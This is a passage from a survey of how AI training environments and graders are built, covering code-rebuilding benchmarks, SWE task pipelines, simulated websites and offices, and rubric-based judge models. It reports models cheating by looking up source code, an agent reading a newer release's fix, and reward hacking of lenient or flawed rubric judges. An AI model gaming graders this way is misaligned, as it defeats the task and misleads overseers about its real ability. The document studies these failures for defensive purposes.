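No model completely rebuilt any of the programs when the benchmark came out in May 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of judge models flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

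Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* sets similar tasks with much larger budgets. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command.

MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so this near-perfect copy counts as a failure. If training used the same rule, the copy would get no more reward than an empty file. Rewarding the share of tests passed avoids this, but ProgramBench warns that the share is a poor guide to how much of a program works, since one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Attempts are also expensive. Eight attempts like the one at gotree, enough for one group comparison, would cost about $2,000 at retail prices.

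The grader has to prevent two shortcuts. An agent that had seen every test could store the answers in a table, so Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average. An agent could also submit a program that calls the original, so the grader runs the submission in a separate container where the original is missing. Models may still remember source code from pretraining. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on programs they showed no sign of having memorised, but it cannot rule out that memory helped.

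There is less evidence that such tasks make good training. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline of agents to build 1,648 environments, drawn from a pool of 30,459 code repositories. Each environment took about 83 million tokens to build. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate those attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that had passed enough of the tests. On ProgramBench, the average share of tests passed rose from 34.9% to 42.8%. But the number of programs on which the model passed at least 95% of the tests fell from seven to three, and it no longer fully rebuilt the one program it had managed before. These counts are so small that the fall could be due to chance.

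Changing the workflow helped much more than training. When the researchers put analysis, programming and review into separate sessions, the untrained model passed 55.7% of the tests and the trained one 56.3%. Training therefore added about half a percentage point, compared with eight points under the ordinary workflow. The experiment also used imitation, so it provides little evidence about the large-scale reinforcement learning that Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

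### Tasks from the history of code

The changes that developers accepted in a project's history are another ready-made standard. SWE-bench set up 12 projects by hand, which is too slow for building a training set, so others later automated the setup.

Most of the difficulty is in getting old software to run. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) had 153,400 candidates left after filtering out unsuitable pull requests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, revising them when they failed. This produced a working setup for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories. The pipeline also ran the tests before and after the developers' change, to confirm that at least one test went from failing to passing and that none broke. These steps removed 86% of the candidates.

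The next version, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 programming languages instead of one. It replaces the fixed installation procedure with an agent that tries commands and reads the errors. About 580,000 candidates yielded 32,079 tasks. The pipeline runs each project's whole test suite, which can catch damage far from the change, and runs it three times to find tests with unstable results. Each task also comes with a list of the functions that the tests call. An agent with such a list for the pylint task would know that it had to write `get_annotation`. The list makes the tests fairer, but it also leaves the agent with one less design decision to make.

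Laboratories do the same on a large scale. DeepSeek searched millions of linked issues and pull requests to find coding tasks for V3.2, and had an agent build the environments. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes over 10,000 environments in nine languages.

These tasks inherit the weaknesses of the projects' tests, and their solutions are public. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest models, describes an agent that was asked to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool. The agent installed a newer release and read the repaired code. Xiaomi now cuts off the environment's network access, deletes each project's later history, and removes leftover files that might contain the solution. It keeps the other packages a project depends on so the agent can still build the software offline.

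Xiaomi's security tasks use records from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs with unusual inputs and has documented tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The agent has to find an input that triggers a particular bug. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone doesn't show that the agent triggered the right one. The grader checks that the type of error and the function where it occurred match the original crash report. An older method accepted an input if it crashed the program before the repair but not after, which wrongly rejects correct inputs whenever the developers' repair was incomplete.

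### Grading the final state of a simulated world

Office work often changes data without producing a program to test. After an agent moves a meeting or updates a customer's address, a grader can check the records, as Turing's grader does in Calendar Gym. This requires an application whose database the grader can read and reset, which rules out most commercial websites.

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) have a coding agent rebuild such sites from screenshots. Their system, VeriEnv, produces a working site with its own database. It also produces functions for querying the database, which the grader can use but the agent being trained cannot. One task, on a copy of apartments.com, is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and name the first one. A short program runs the same search directly, gets "Reed-Hill Apartments",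 and stores that name for the grader to look for in the agent's answer.

Building a site with about 50 tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, or roughly seven cents a task. Human-built copies cost thousands of times more. But the quality is uneven, and 39 of the 136 sites never worked properly. Four graduate students who checked a small sample found that 90% of the tasks were possible but that the grader was right only 76% of the time. The most common fault was that resetting a site refilled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. A grader with an outdated answer is wrong every time, even if it is deterministic, as Chae and colleagues stress theirs are. Running the short program again after each reset solves the problem.

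Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-GYM* that if one agent both prepares a task and writes its grader, the grader tends to check for the agent's own steps instead of the result. They therefore use two agents. The first sets up two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task already done. The second agent reads the instruction, inspects both machines and writes the grader without seeing the first agent's scripts. The process repeats until the grader distinguishes the finished machine from the unfinished one.

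CUA-Gym has 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications. Each application's data is separate from its code, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox, a few messages about a deadline, or a large backlog. Each attempt gets its own copy of the data, and many attempts can use one application at once.

Models trained in both kinds of simulated world improved:

| Training | Model | Test | Before | After |
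|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite (imitation sites) | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| VeriEnv | Llama 3.2 3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | Mind2Web-Online (live sites) | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| VeriEnv | Llama 3.2 3B | Mind2Web-Online | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B | OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B | WebArena (imitation sites) | 40.8% | 44.5% |
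| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The VeriEnv models are small and learned by imitating successful attempts. The CUA-Gym models first imitated a stronger model, then went through reinforcement learning. After imitation, the smaller CUA-Gym model scored about 53% on the desktop test, slightly less than before, so its gain came from reinforcement learning. The largest CUA-Gym runs were each done only once.

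Wang and colleagues also claim that more data cannot make up for too few environments. They trained one model on 3,000 recorded attempts from 10 environments, another on 3,000 from 80, and a third on 6,000 from 80. Going from 10 environments to 80 helped a little, and doubling the number of attempts helped more. To support their claim, they would have needed a fourth model trained on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments.

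A check of the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that deletes a customer's record and re-enters it with one digit corrected leaves the same data as an agent that only corrects the digit. In a real company, the deletion might also cancel the customer's orders. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A grader can also miss damage in places it doesn't inspect, so Xiaomi adds checks that unrelated files and records are unchanged.

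### How Xiaomi builds a simulated office

Xiaomi wants its office environments to resemble professional work, but it also needs to run thousands of attempts and reset each environment to exactly the same starting point. To do both, it keeps the materials realistic and simulates outside services. It collects real documents and either uses them directly or bases new ones on them. Software that works offline is used unchanged. For software that depends on an outside service, agents write a local imitation that reproduces a chosen set of operations, including their error messages.

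The contents also have to agree with one another. For example, an invoice and the accounts database should show different totals only if the discrepancy is deliberate. A planning agent therefore researches the scenario on the web and specifies the files and records, other agents produce them, and a reviewer compares names, sums and dates across the environment.

Programs grade whatever has a definite value, such as a database entry or a file format, and a judge model grades more open-ended content. Xiaomi reports thousands of these environments. Its models improved on coding, office, visual and security tests during training, but they trained on all these areas together, so the results don't show how much the simulated offices contributed.

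### Copies or the live web?

Browser Use, a company whose software lets AI agents operate web browsers, thinks copies of websites are the wrong approach because they "strip out the properties that make the live web hard" (Yue, *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*). The company instead starts with several hundred million requests from its users, merges similar ones to leave about ten million, and takes a sample. About 13% of the sampled requests are suitable, and just under 5% of the sample remains after checks for personal data, feasibility and difficulty.

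The tasks are real but far from representative. Browser Use removes any task that would make a purchase, submit a form or do something else irreversible, because every attempt would repeat the action on a real site. The remaining tasks mostly involve finding and comparing information. A copy of a site is most useful for ordering, booking and updating, since an agent can place the same order a thousand times and a program can check each one.

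Browser Use also cannot read the sites' databases, so it grades with a rubric and a judge model. To write the rubric, an agent studies 18 attempts by nine models and looks up the facts on the live site. It records the date of each check, which matters because websites change. Yue says the biggest reason that once-possible tasks become impossible is that they go out of date.

Supporters of training on copies of websites object that agents on the live web can disturb other users, and that many sites block agents with CAPTCHAs, limit how often they can visit, or require an account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their copies leave out logins, connections to other services, slow responses and rare server failures, so an agent trained only on such copies gets no practice working out whether a payment went through after the page froze.

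Financial interests may influence some of these views. Browser Use says it has the right to sell the content of its tasks, which is worth more if laboratories distrust simulated copies. Turing and several start-ups sell simulated applications, so they have the opposite interest. Xiaomi and Alibaba, which employs some of the CUA-Gym researchers, develop models and benefit from any cheap way to train them. Chae and colleagues are university researchers with public funding and no obvious product to promote.

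The best evidence for training on copies is in the Mind2Web-Online rows of the table, where models trained only on copies improved on live sites. But the test left out tasks on sites that block agents, which are part of what makes the live web hard. Chae and colleagues also found that VeriEnv did better than PAE, an earlier method that trains on the original sites and grades with a judge model, though the two methods also use different tasks and graders, and the "original" sites were WebArena's imitations. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same tasks, once on live sites and once on copies.

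For some applications, a builder can avoid the choice by installing the real software. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, listed about 16,600 applications that people use at work and found about 3,400 that are free, need no online account or special hardware, and have a graphical interface. They built environments for 200 applications, including radiology and astronomy programs. When an important application doesn't qualify, they use the closest one that does, so an agent may learn a free substitute for the program an office uses. The applications have no common interface for checking results, so the researchers use a judge model that looks at screenshots, and they give it some hidden facts, such as the true location of a tumour in a scan.

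### Results that can be measured

In some tasks, the goal is to make a number as large or as small as possible, so they need no reference program or stored answer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on such problems. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs the program and scores the result, and the system uses the better programs as starting points for further changes.

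One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The evaluator checks that no hexagons overlap or stick out, then measures the large hexagon's side. The shortest side previously known was 3.943, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 3.931. The evaluator could score this improvement without anyone having to know beforehand that it was possible. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

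AlphaEvolve improves programs without changing the model's weights, but a trainer could use the same scores as rewards. These scores are fine-grained, so eight valid arrangements of hexagons would seldom tie. The evaluator still has to be exact, because if it allows tiny overlaps to account for rounding, a long search will probably find arrangements that use them.

Wasted computing capacity is close to what Google wants to reduce, but few goals have a measure that matches them so closely. In an office move, for example, a program can measure how far people sit from their teammates, but the plan with the smallest distance might put the whole payroll team in a corridor.

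### Waiting for events

Forecasts are easy to grade once the event has happened. A common method is to penalise the square of the error:

penalty = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. Forecasting the true chance gives the lowest average penalty, so exaggerating doesn't improve a model's average score.

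A single outcome is a noisy grade, though. An event with a 70% chance of happening fails to happen three times in ten, and an attempt that said 40% then scores better than one that correctly said 70%. Training software that compares the two attempts will reinforce the worse forecast. These errors cancel out only over many questions. If one forecaster always gives the correct 70% and another always says 60%, it takes about 340 independent questions before the first one's expected lead is twice its standard error.

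Builders also can't wait for next year's events to train a model. They can use questions about the past, but they must make sure that the model hasn't already learned the outcome and that its search tools don't reveal it. The more recent the model's knowledge, the fewer past events are left to ask about. Forecasting also tests predictions rather than advice. If a company follows an agent's plan and sales rise, the increase doesn't show what would have happened under a different plan.

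### Proofs about software

Tests check a program on chosen inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. The obstacle has been the work required to write proofs, which came to 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system. Models such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 already write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and a trainer could reward an agent for writing such proofs about software.

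A proof checker makes a strong grader because it accepts any valid proof, however the agent found it. But the proof covers only the property as stated. For example, one result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it doesn't show that the programs give correct answers.

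This matters more if the agent may change the code, for example to repair a bug that makes the property false. The easiest way to prove that a date function never crashes is to replace it with one that always returns 1 January. A builder can prevent this by also running the project's tests or by requiring a proof of a stronger property, such as that the function follows the Gregorian calendar. The library would then disagree with Excel, which treats 1900 as a leap year, and somebody would have to decide whether the library's users wanted that.

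## Grading by rubrics and judge models

Builders can train models on work that has no answer key and no tests by putting criteria into a rubric and having a judge model score attempts against it. For example, a program can check that a condolence note to a client is under 150 words and names the person who died, but it can't judge the note's tone. A language model can judge whether the note sounds sincere and whether it tries to sell the client something.

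### Turning a checklist into a reward

The usual formula gives an attempt credit for each criterion it meets:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Researchers had mostly used rubrics to test models until Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train one. The team, at the training-data company Scale AI, collected about 40,000 questions in medicine and science and had language models write a rubric for each one from a reference answer. The rubrics average seven or eight criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

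One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A shows the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no working.

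| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Half | No |
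| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |

A strict judge gives no credit for half-met criteria. Answer A then gets 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, a reward of 0.32, and answer B gets 2.6 points, a reward of 0.49. A lenient judge that accepts the half-met criteria gives answer A 2.7 points, a reward of 0.51, so answer A scores higher than answer B despite its risky dose.

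A builder can prevent this by making the safe dose a requirement that no other merit can outweigh, like the blockers in FrontierCode. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the reward depends first on how many hard rules an answer satisfies, and graded principles only break ties. The judge can also run Python to check mechanical requirements such as a word limit.

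Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best version, the judge was shown the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, which replaced the formula. Compared with a model trained on ratings made without a rubric, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points.

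A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions from HealthBench, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
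| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric made from a reference answer added 12. So part of the method's success depends on already having a good answer to each question. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect habits that it scores highly. The multiple-choice gain doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

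### What happens under longer training

Two later studies from Scale AI found that the same judge becomes unreliable as training continues. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 600 updates with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If GPT-4o-mini were too generous by a fixed amount, this pattern would not appear, because both scores would still move in the same direction.

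The fault could lie with the judge or the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by having three leading models regrade the answers against the same criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria on medical answers. Training then concentrated on such mistakes. The share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

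Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In about a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, it accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

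Better judges did not make up for flaws in the rubrics. The three leading models compared medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. The rubrics' weighting helps explain this, because 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding a fault. A rubric's author can't list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might add, as they can with the facts it should mention.

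No doctors took part in that comparison, so the models may have penalized long answers more than a doctor would. But the finding also weakens the evidence from HealthBench, where about three-quarters of the weight rewards answers for including something, so a model can raise its score partly by saying more.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a judge by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between training updates 68 and 478. With a bonus for self-praise, training on medical questions lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The researchers suspect that the model did not exploit the other two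 faults because it rarely produced the rewarded feature, which would fit the earlier evidence on which loopholes models find.

Several remedies partly help. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every update, so that no single trick would always work. On science questions, ignoring half of the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges 20 to 30 narrow criteria into two to five broad ones, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers had earned credit just by claiming to be correct, so the revised judge must quote the text that satisfies each criterion. That study also shows that a rubric can stop being useful without the score falling. After 600 updates, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer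 separate better answers from worse ones in those groups.

### Teaching a model to design web pages

Most of these remedies start with a rubric and try to limit the damage it does. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) instead tested every criterion before it could affect the reward. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small coding model, to build and repair web pages. The model has up to 20 turns to edit the code. It cannot process images, so it reads a text report on its page that lists details such as heading sizes and text that runs off the screen.

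Five layers of checks grade the finished page:

| Layer | What it checks | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gates and functional tests | Whether the page builds, displays and works, without cheating or new damage | Failing a gate gives 0; the share of functional tests passed earns credit |
| Rendering measures | Properties such as text contrast and spacing, calculated at four screen widths | Earns credit |
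| Rubric judges | Criteria specific to the request, scored by two models | Earns credit |
| Relative preference | Which of two attempts at the same page a judge prefers | Earns credit |
| Expert panel | Which of two pages designers prefer, without knowing who made them | None directly, but it decides which measures the reward can use |

The researchers considered 16 rendering measures and 10 rubric dimensions. To enter the reward, each had to pass four tests:

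1. **Agreement with experts.** When designers prefer one page to another, the measure must rank the pages the same way at least 85% of the time.
2. **Response to planted defects.** When the researchers spoil one feature of a page, such as its spacing, the score must fall, and it must recover after they repair the feature. This has to happen in at least 90% of cases.
3. **Resistance to gaming.** The measure may prefer a page built to exploit it over a page that experts prefer at most 20% of the time.
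4. **Stability.** Repeated checks must agree at least 90% of the time, even when the screen width changes slightly.

Seven of the 16 rendering measures passed: text contrast, spacing, type sizes, consistent components, visual hierarchy, accessibility and adaptation to different screens. The nine that failed included alignment, line length and colour palette. Six of the ten rubric dimensions passed, but the wording of the page, its power to persuade visitors to act, and its craftsmanship did not. The researchers could not test whether a page follows a requested artistic style, because they had only 240 pairs of pages with expert verdicts. They calculated that estimating agreement to within five percentage points takes about 385 pairs per dimension.

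The approved measures mostly cover published standards and faults that designers readily name, so the tests leave out much of what people mean by taste. They also leave some exploits open. For example, a model can raise its spacing score by making every gap on the page the same size. The researchers had a measure to counter this, which checked whether related items sit close together, but it failed the tests and isn't in the reward. The rubric judges may still notice the problem.

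In the study's worked example, the model builds a page from a written request. The page passes the gates and 13 of 14 functional tests, for a score of 0.93. It scores 0.89 on the rendering measures, 0.76 on the rubric and 0.67 on relative preference. The functional tests have a weight of 0.1 and the other three scores 0.3 each, and there is a penalty of 0.02 for length and extra turns:

0.1 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.67 − 0.02 = 0.77

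The preference score is coarse because each attempt takes part in only three comparisons. The model makes eight attempts at each page, and the judge makes 12 comparisons among them. A score of 0.67 means two wins out of three, and a third win would have added 0.1 to the reward. The preference scores in a group always average one half, so they can rank the attempts but can't show whether the model is improving.

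To detect exploitation, the software checks whether the judges' scores on a type of task rise while those of an expert or a judge kept out of training do not. If it finds this divergence, which Yang and colleagues observed, it suspends that type of task.

### Did the model learn taste?

Choubey and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model and with the original model given an automatically improved prompt. The "Taste Index" averages six measures of page quality, and distinctiveness is how much pages for different requests differ.

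| Measure | Original model | Improved prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste Index, familiar task families | 0.630 | 0.690 | 0.795 |
| Taste Index, held-out task families | 0.598 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| Expert comparisons won against the original, held-out | – | 55% | 60% |
| Distinctiveness, held-out | 0.470 | 0.532 | 0.454 |

The Taste Index includes some of the measures that training rewarded, so the experts' preferences are better evidence. The experts preferred the trained model's pages in 60% of 400 comparisons, with a margin of error of about five points, so the improvement is real but modest. When they compared the trained model with the improved prompt, the trained model won 55% of 200 comparisons, which could be due to chance. When the model could no longer inspect and revise its pages, it kept only about a third of its gain in the Taste Index.

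Distinctiveness fell slightly, and the researchers' explanation is plausible. Their measures of generic design could not pass the first test, because unusual pages aren't necessarily better and experts don't consistently prefer them. As a result, in tasks that asked for a particular artistic style, 80% of the reward came from judge models, which favour conventional designs. Pages became more distinctive with the improved prompt, which told the model to choose an explicit direction.

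The study doesn't show that the admission tests made training better, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on all 26 candidates. On an outside benchmark, the trained model scored 3.5 points below AesCoder-4B, a model of the same size trained with a reward based on screenshots. The programmed checks also had gaps. On tasks that asked the model to make a desktop page work on every screen, it could score 0.48 by leaving the page unchanged.

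### How well judge models agree with people

Disagreement among experts complicates any test of a judge model. OpenAI measured this disagreement with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI also built a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts.

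A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, and experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the distance from 50% to the experts' level.

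The grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's own stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Such a bias would matter in training, where a laboratory may well use one of its models to grade another. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, and it doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

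Results in other studies depend on the judge and on what it judges. *InsightPro* (2026) compares judges' ratings of 72 research ideas with those of three experts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares five older judge models with three human raters on everyday questions in Indian languages.

| What the judge assessed | Measure | Judge with people | People with one another |
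|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval) | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Research ideas, GPT-6 Astra (*InsightPro*) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Whether an answer does what the task requires (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Correlation | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Whether an answer contains made-up content (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Correlation | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Whether the language is acceptable (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Correlation | 0.21 | 0.36 |

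The last three rows come from the same judges, people and answers. The judges came close to human agreement on whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, but not on the two criteria the researchers class as subjective. Better models may narrow this gap. In *InsightPro*, a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.43, while GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with one another, except on soundness. Soundness may be the most important quality of a research idea, but it was also the criterion on which the experts agreed least.

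Agreement among judge models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. A panel of judges can look reliable because its members share a mistake. On the two subjective criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues' judges agreed with one another about as much as the people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of that level. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewrote the parts of a rubric that judges disagreed about. On one set of text summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the grading of Thai law essays. Where the rubric gave no guidance, the judge models settled on one reading while the human examiners differed.

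A judge that works well on human writing may also do worse on model-written text, which is all it grades in reinforcement learning. *BenGER* (2026) tested a judge on answers to German legal problems. Human reviewers' marks for the same answer typically spanned 23.9 points, and the judge's average mark was almost identical to theirs. Measured against an expert's reference marks, the judge was good enough to replace a reviewer on human-written answers but not on model-written ones.

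### Does a rubric make quality checkable?

Supporters of rubrics argue that splitting quality into criteria makes it practical to check work that has no verifiable answer (for example, in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026). Critics can reply that this only moves the unverifiable part into the judge's decisions, where it is harder to see. Who is right depends largely on what the judge has to assess under each criterion.

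Some criteria leave the judge little to decide. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 15,096 tasks for agents by removing important details from the instructions and giving those details to a simulated user. The reward averages the share of subgoals the agent completes and the share of necessary questions it asks, and falls to zero if the agent does anything forbidden. In an office move, for example, such a rubric could reward asking where the personnel files will be overnight, and the judge would only have to find that question in the record. Someone has to decide beforehand, however, which questions are necessary. Small models trained this way beat a larger one on several tests of agents, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the new tasks.

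Other criteria, such as whether a page shows good craftsmanship, are still hard to verify, though each covers only part of the task. A rubric still helps by showing how much of the grade depends on them, so that a builder can check the judge model's grades against experts' on that part or leave it out. But leaving it out can make the output worse, as the less distinctive web pages and the longer medical answers show.

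Rubrics have extended training to useful work, and designers could see the difference in the web pages. But the gains are smaller than the judges' scores suggest, and they can reverse if training goes on too long. Builders therefore need a measure independent of the reward to decide when to stop, ideally from experts who review a sample of the work without the rubric. For condolence notes, that would mean asking people who have received them. If the judge model rates sincerity differently than these people do, further training will only raise its scores, without making the notes sound more sincere to them.

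## How a candidate task is tested before training

Builders can catch many faults in a task before a model trains on it. They first check that the task is possible and that its grader passes good work and fails bad work. They then measure how often the model succeeds, to see whether it can learn from the task. They check in this order because a low success rate can mean that the task is broken rather than hard.

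| Test | For the leap-day bug | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state fails | The hidden tests fail on the broken library | The grader passes an agent that does nothing |
| The reference solution passes | The tests pass on the maintainers' repair | Faulty installation or unreliable tests |
| Somebody solves it without the answer | An engineer who hasn't seen the repair fixes the bug | Missing information |
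| A different correct solution passes | A rewritten date function passes | A grader that is too strict |
| A wrong solution or shortcut fails | A function that handles only 29 February 2024 fails | A grader that is too lenient |

### The start must fail and the reference must pass

The first two tests need no model. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on an agent that operates desktop software, combines them into a condition that every training task must satisfy, where R is the grader's verdict:

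R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference state) = 1

A coding task's grader should pass the reference repair and fail the unedited code, but many published tasks don't meet this requirement. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes how the company, which sells computing for AI training, put 23 public collections with about 365,000 tasks behind one interface. For several coding collections, the company applied each reference repair in a fresh container and retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones. It also ran the graders on unedited code and dropped any task where that code passed.

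| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

These five collections kept 34,554 of 65,973 tasks, or 52%. Prime Intellect had not yet validated some of the other collections, so the 365,000 tasks it connected include some it had not checked. The low figure for SWE-rebench V2 is surprising because its builders had already run every project's tests three times, but a task that works on its builders' machines may not work on others. Part of the loss came from whole programming languages whose container images were broken.

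A very poor grader can still satisfy the condition. Suppose a grader checks only whether the agent changed the file containing the date function. It fails the untouched library and passes the maintainers' repair, but it also passes an agent that only adds a blank line to that file. *UI-Mate* warns that the reference solution and the grader can share a blind spot, which is likely if one model misread the instruction and then wrote both.

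### Doing nothing must not pass

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examines τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The grader checks whether the database is correct at the end and, on some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains required text. An agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

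In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. Checking only the database can't distinguish refusing from ignoring the customer, because both leave it unchanged. Requiring certain text in the agent's response helps only if that text is hard to produce by accident. If the required text is just "4", an agent can pass by returning all the data it can find.

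A filter that drops every task an idle agent passes would remove the tasks where the agent should refuse a refund. An agent trained on the remaining tasks would see only requests it should grant. The builder can keep the refusal tasks by also checking that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it could not give a refund.

### Somebody without the answer must be able to solve it

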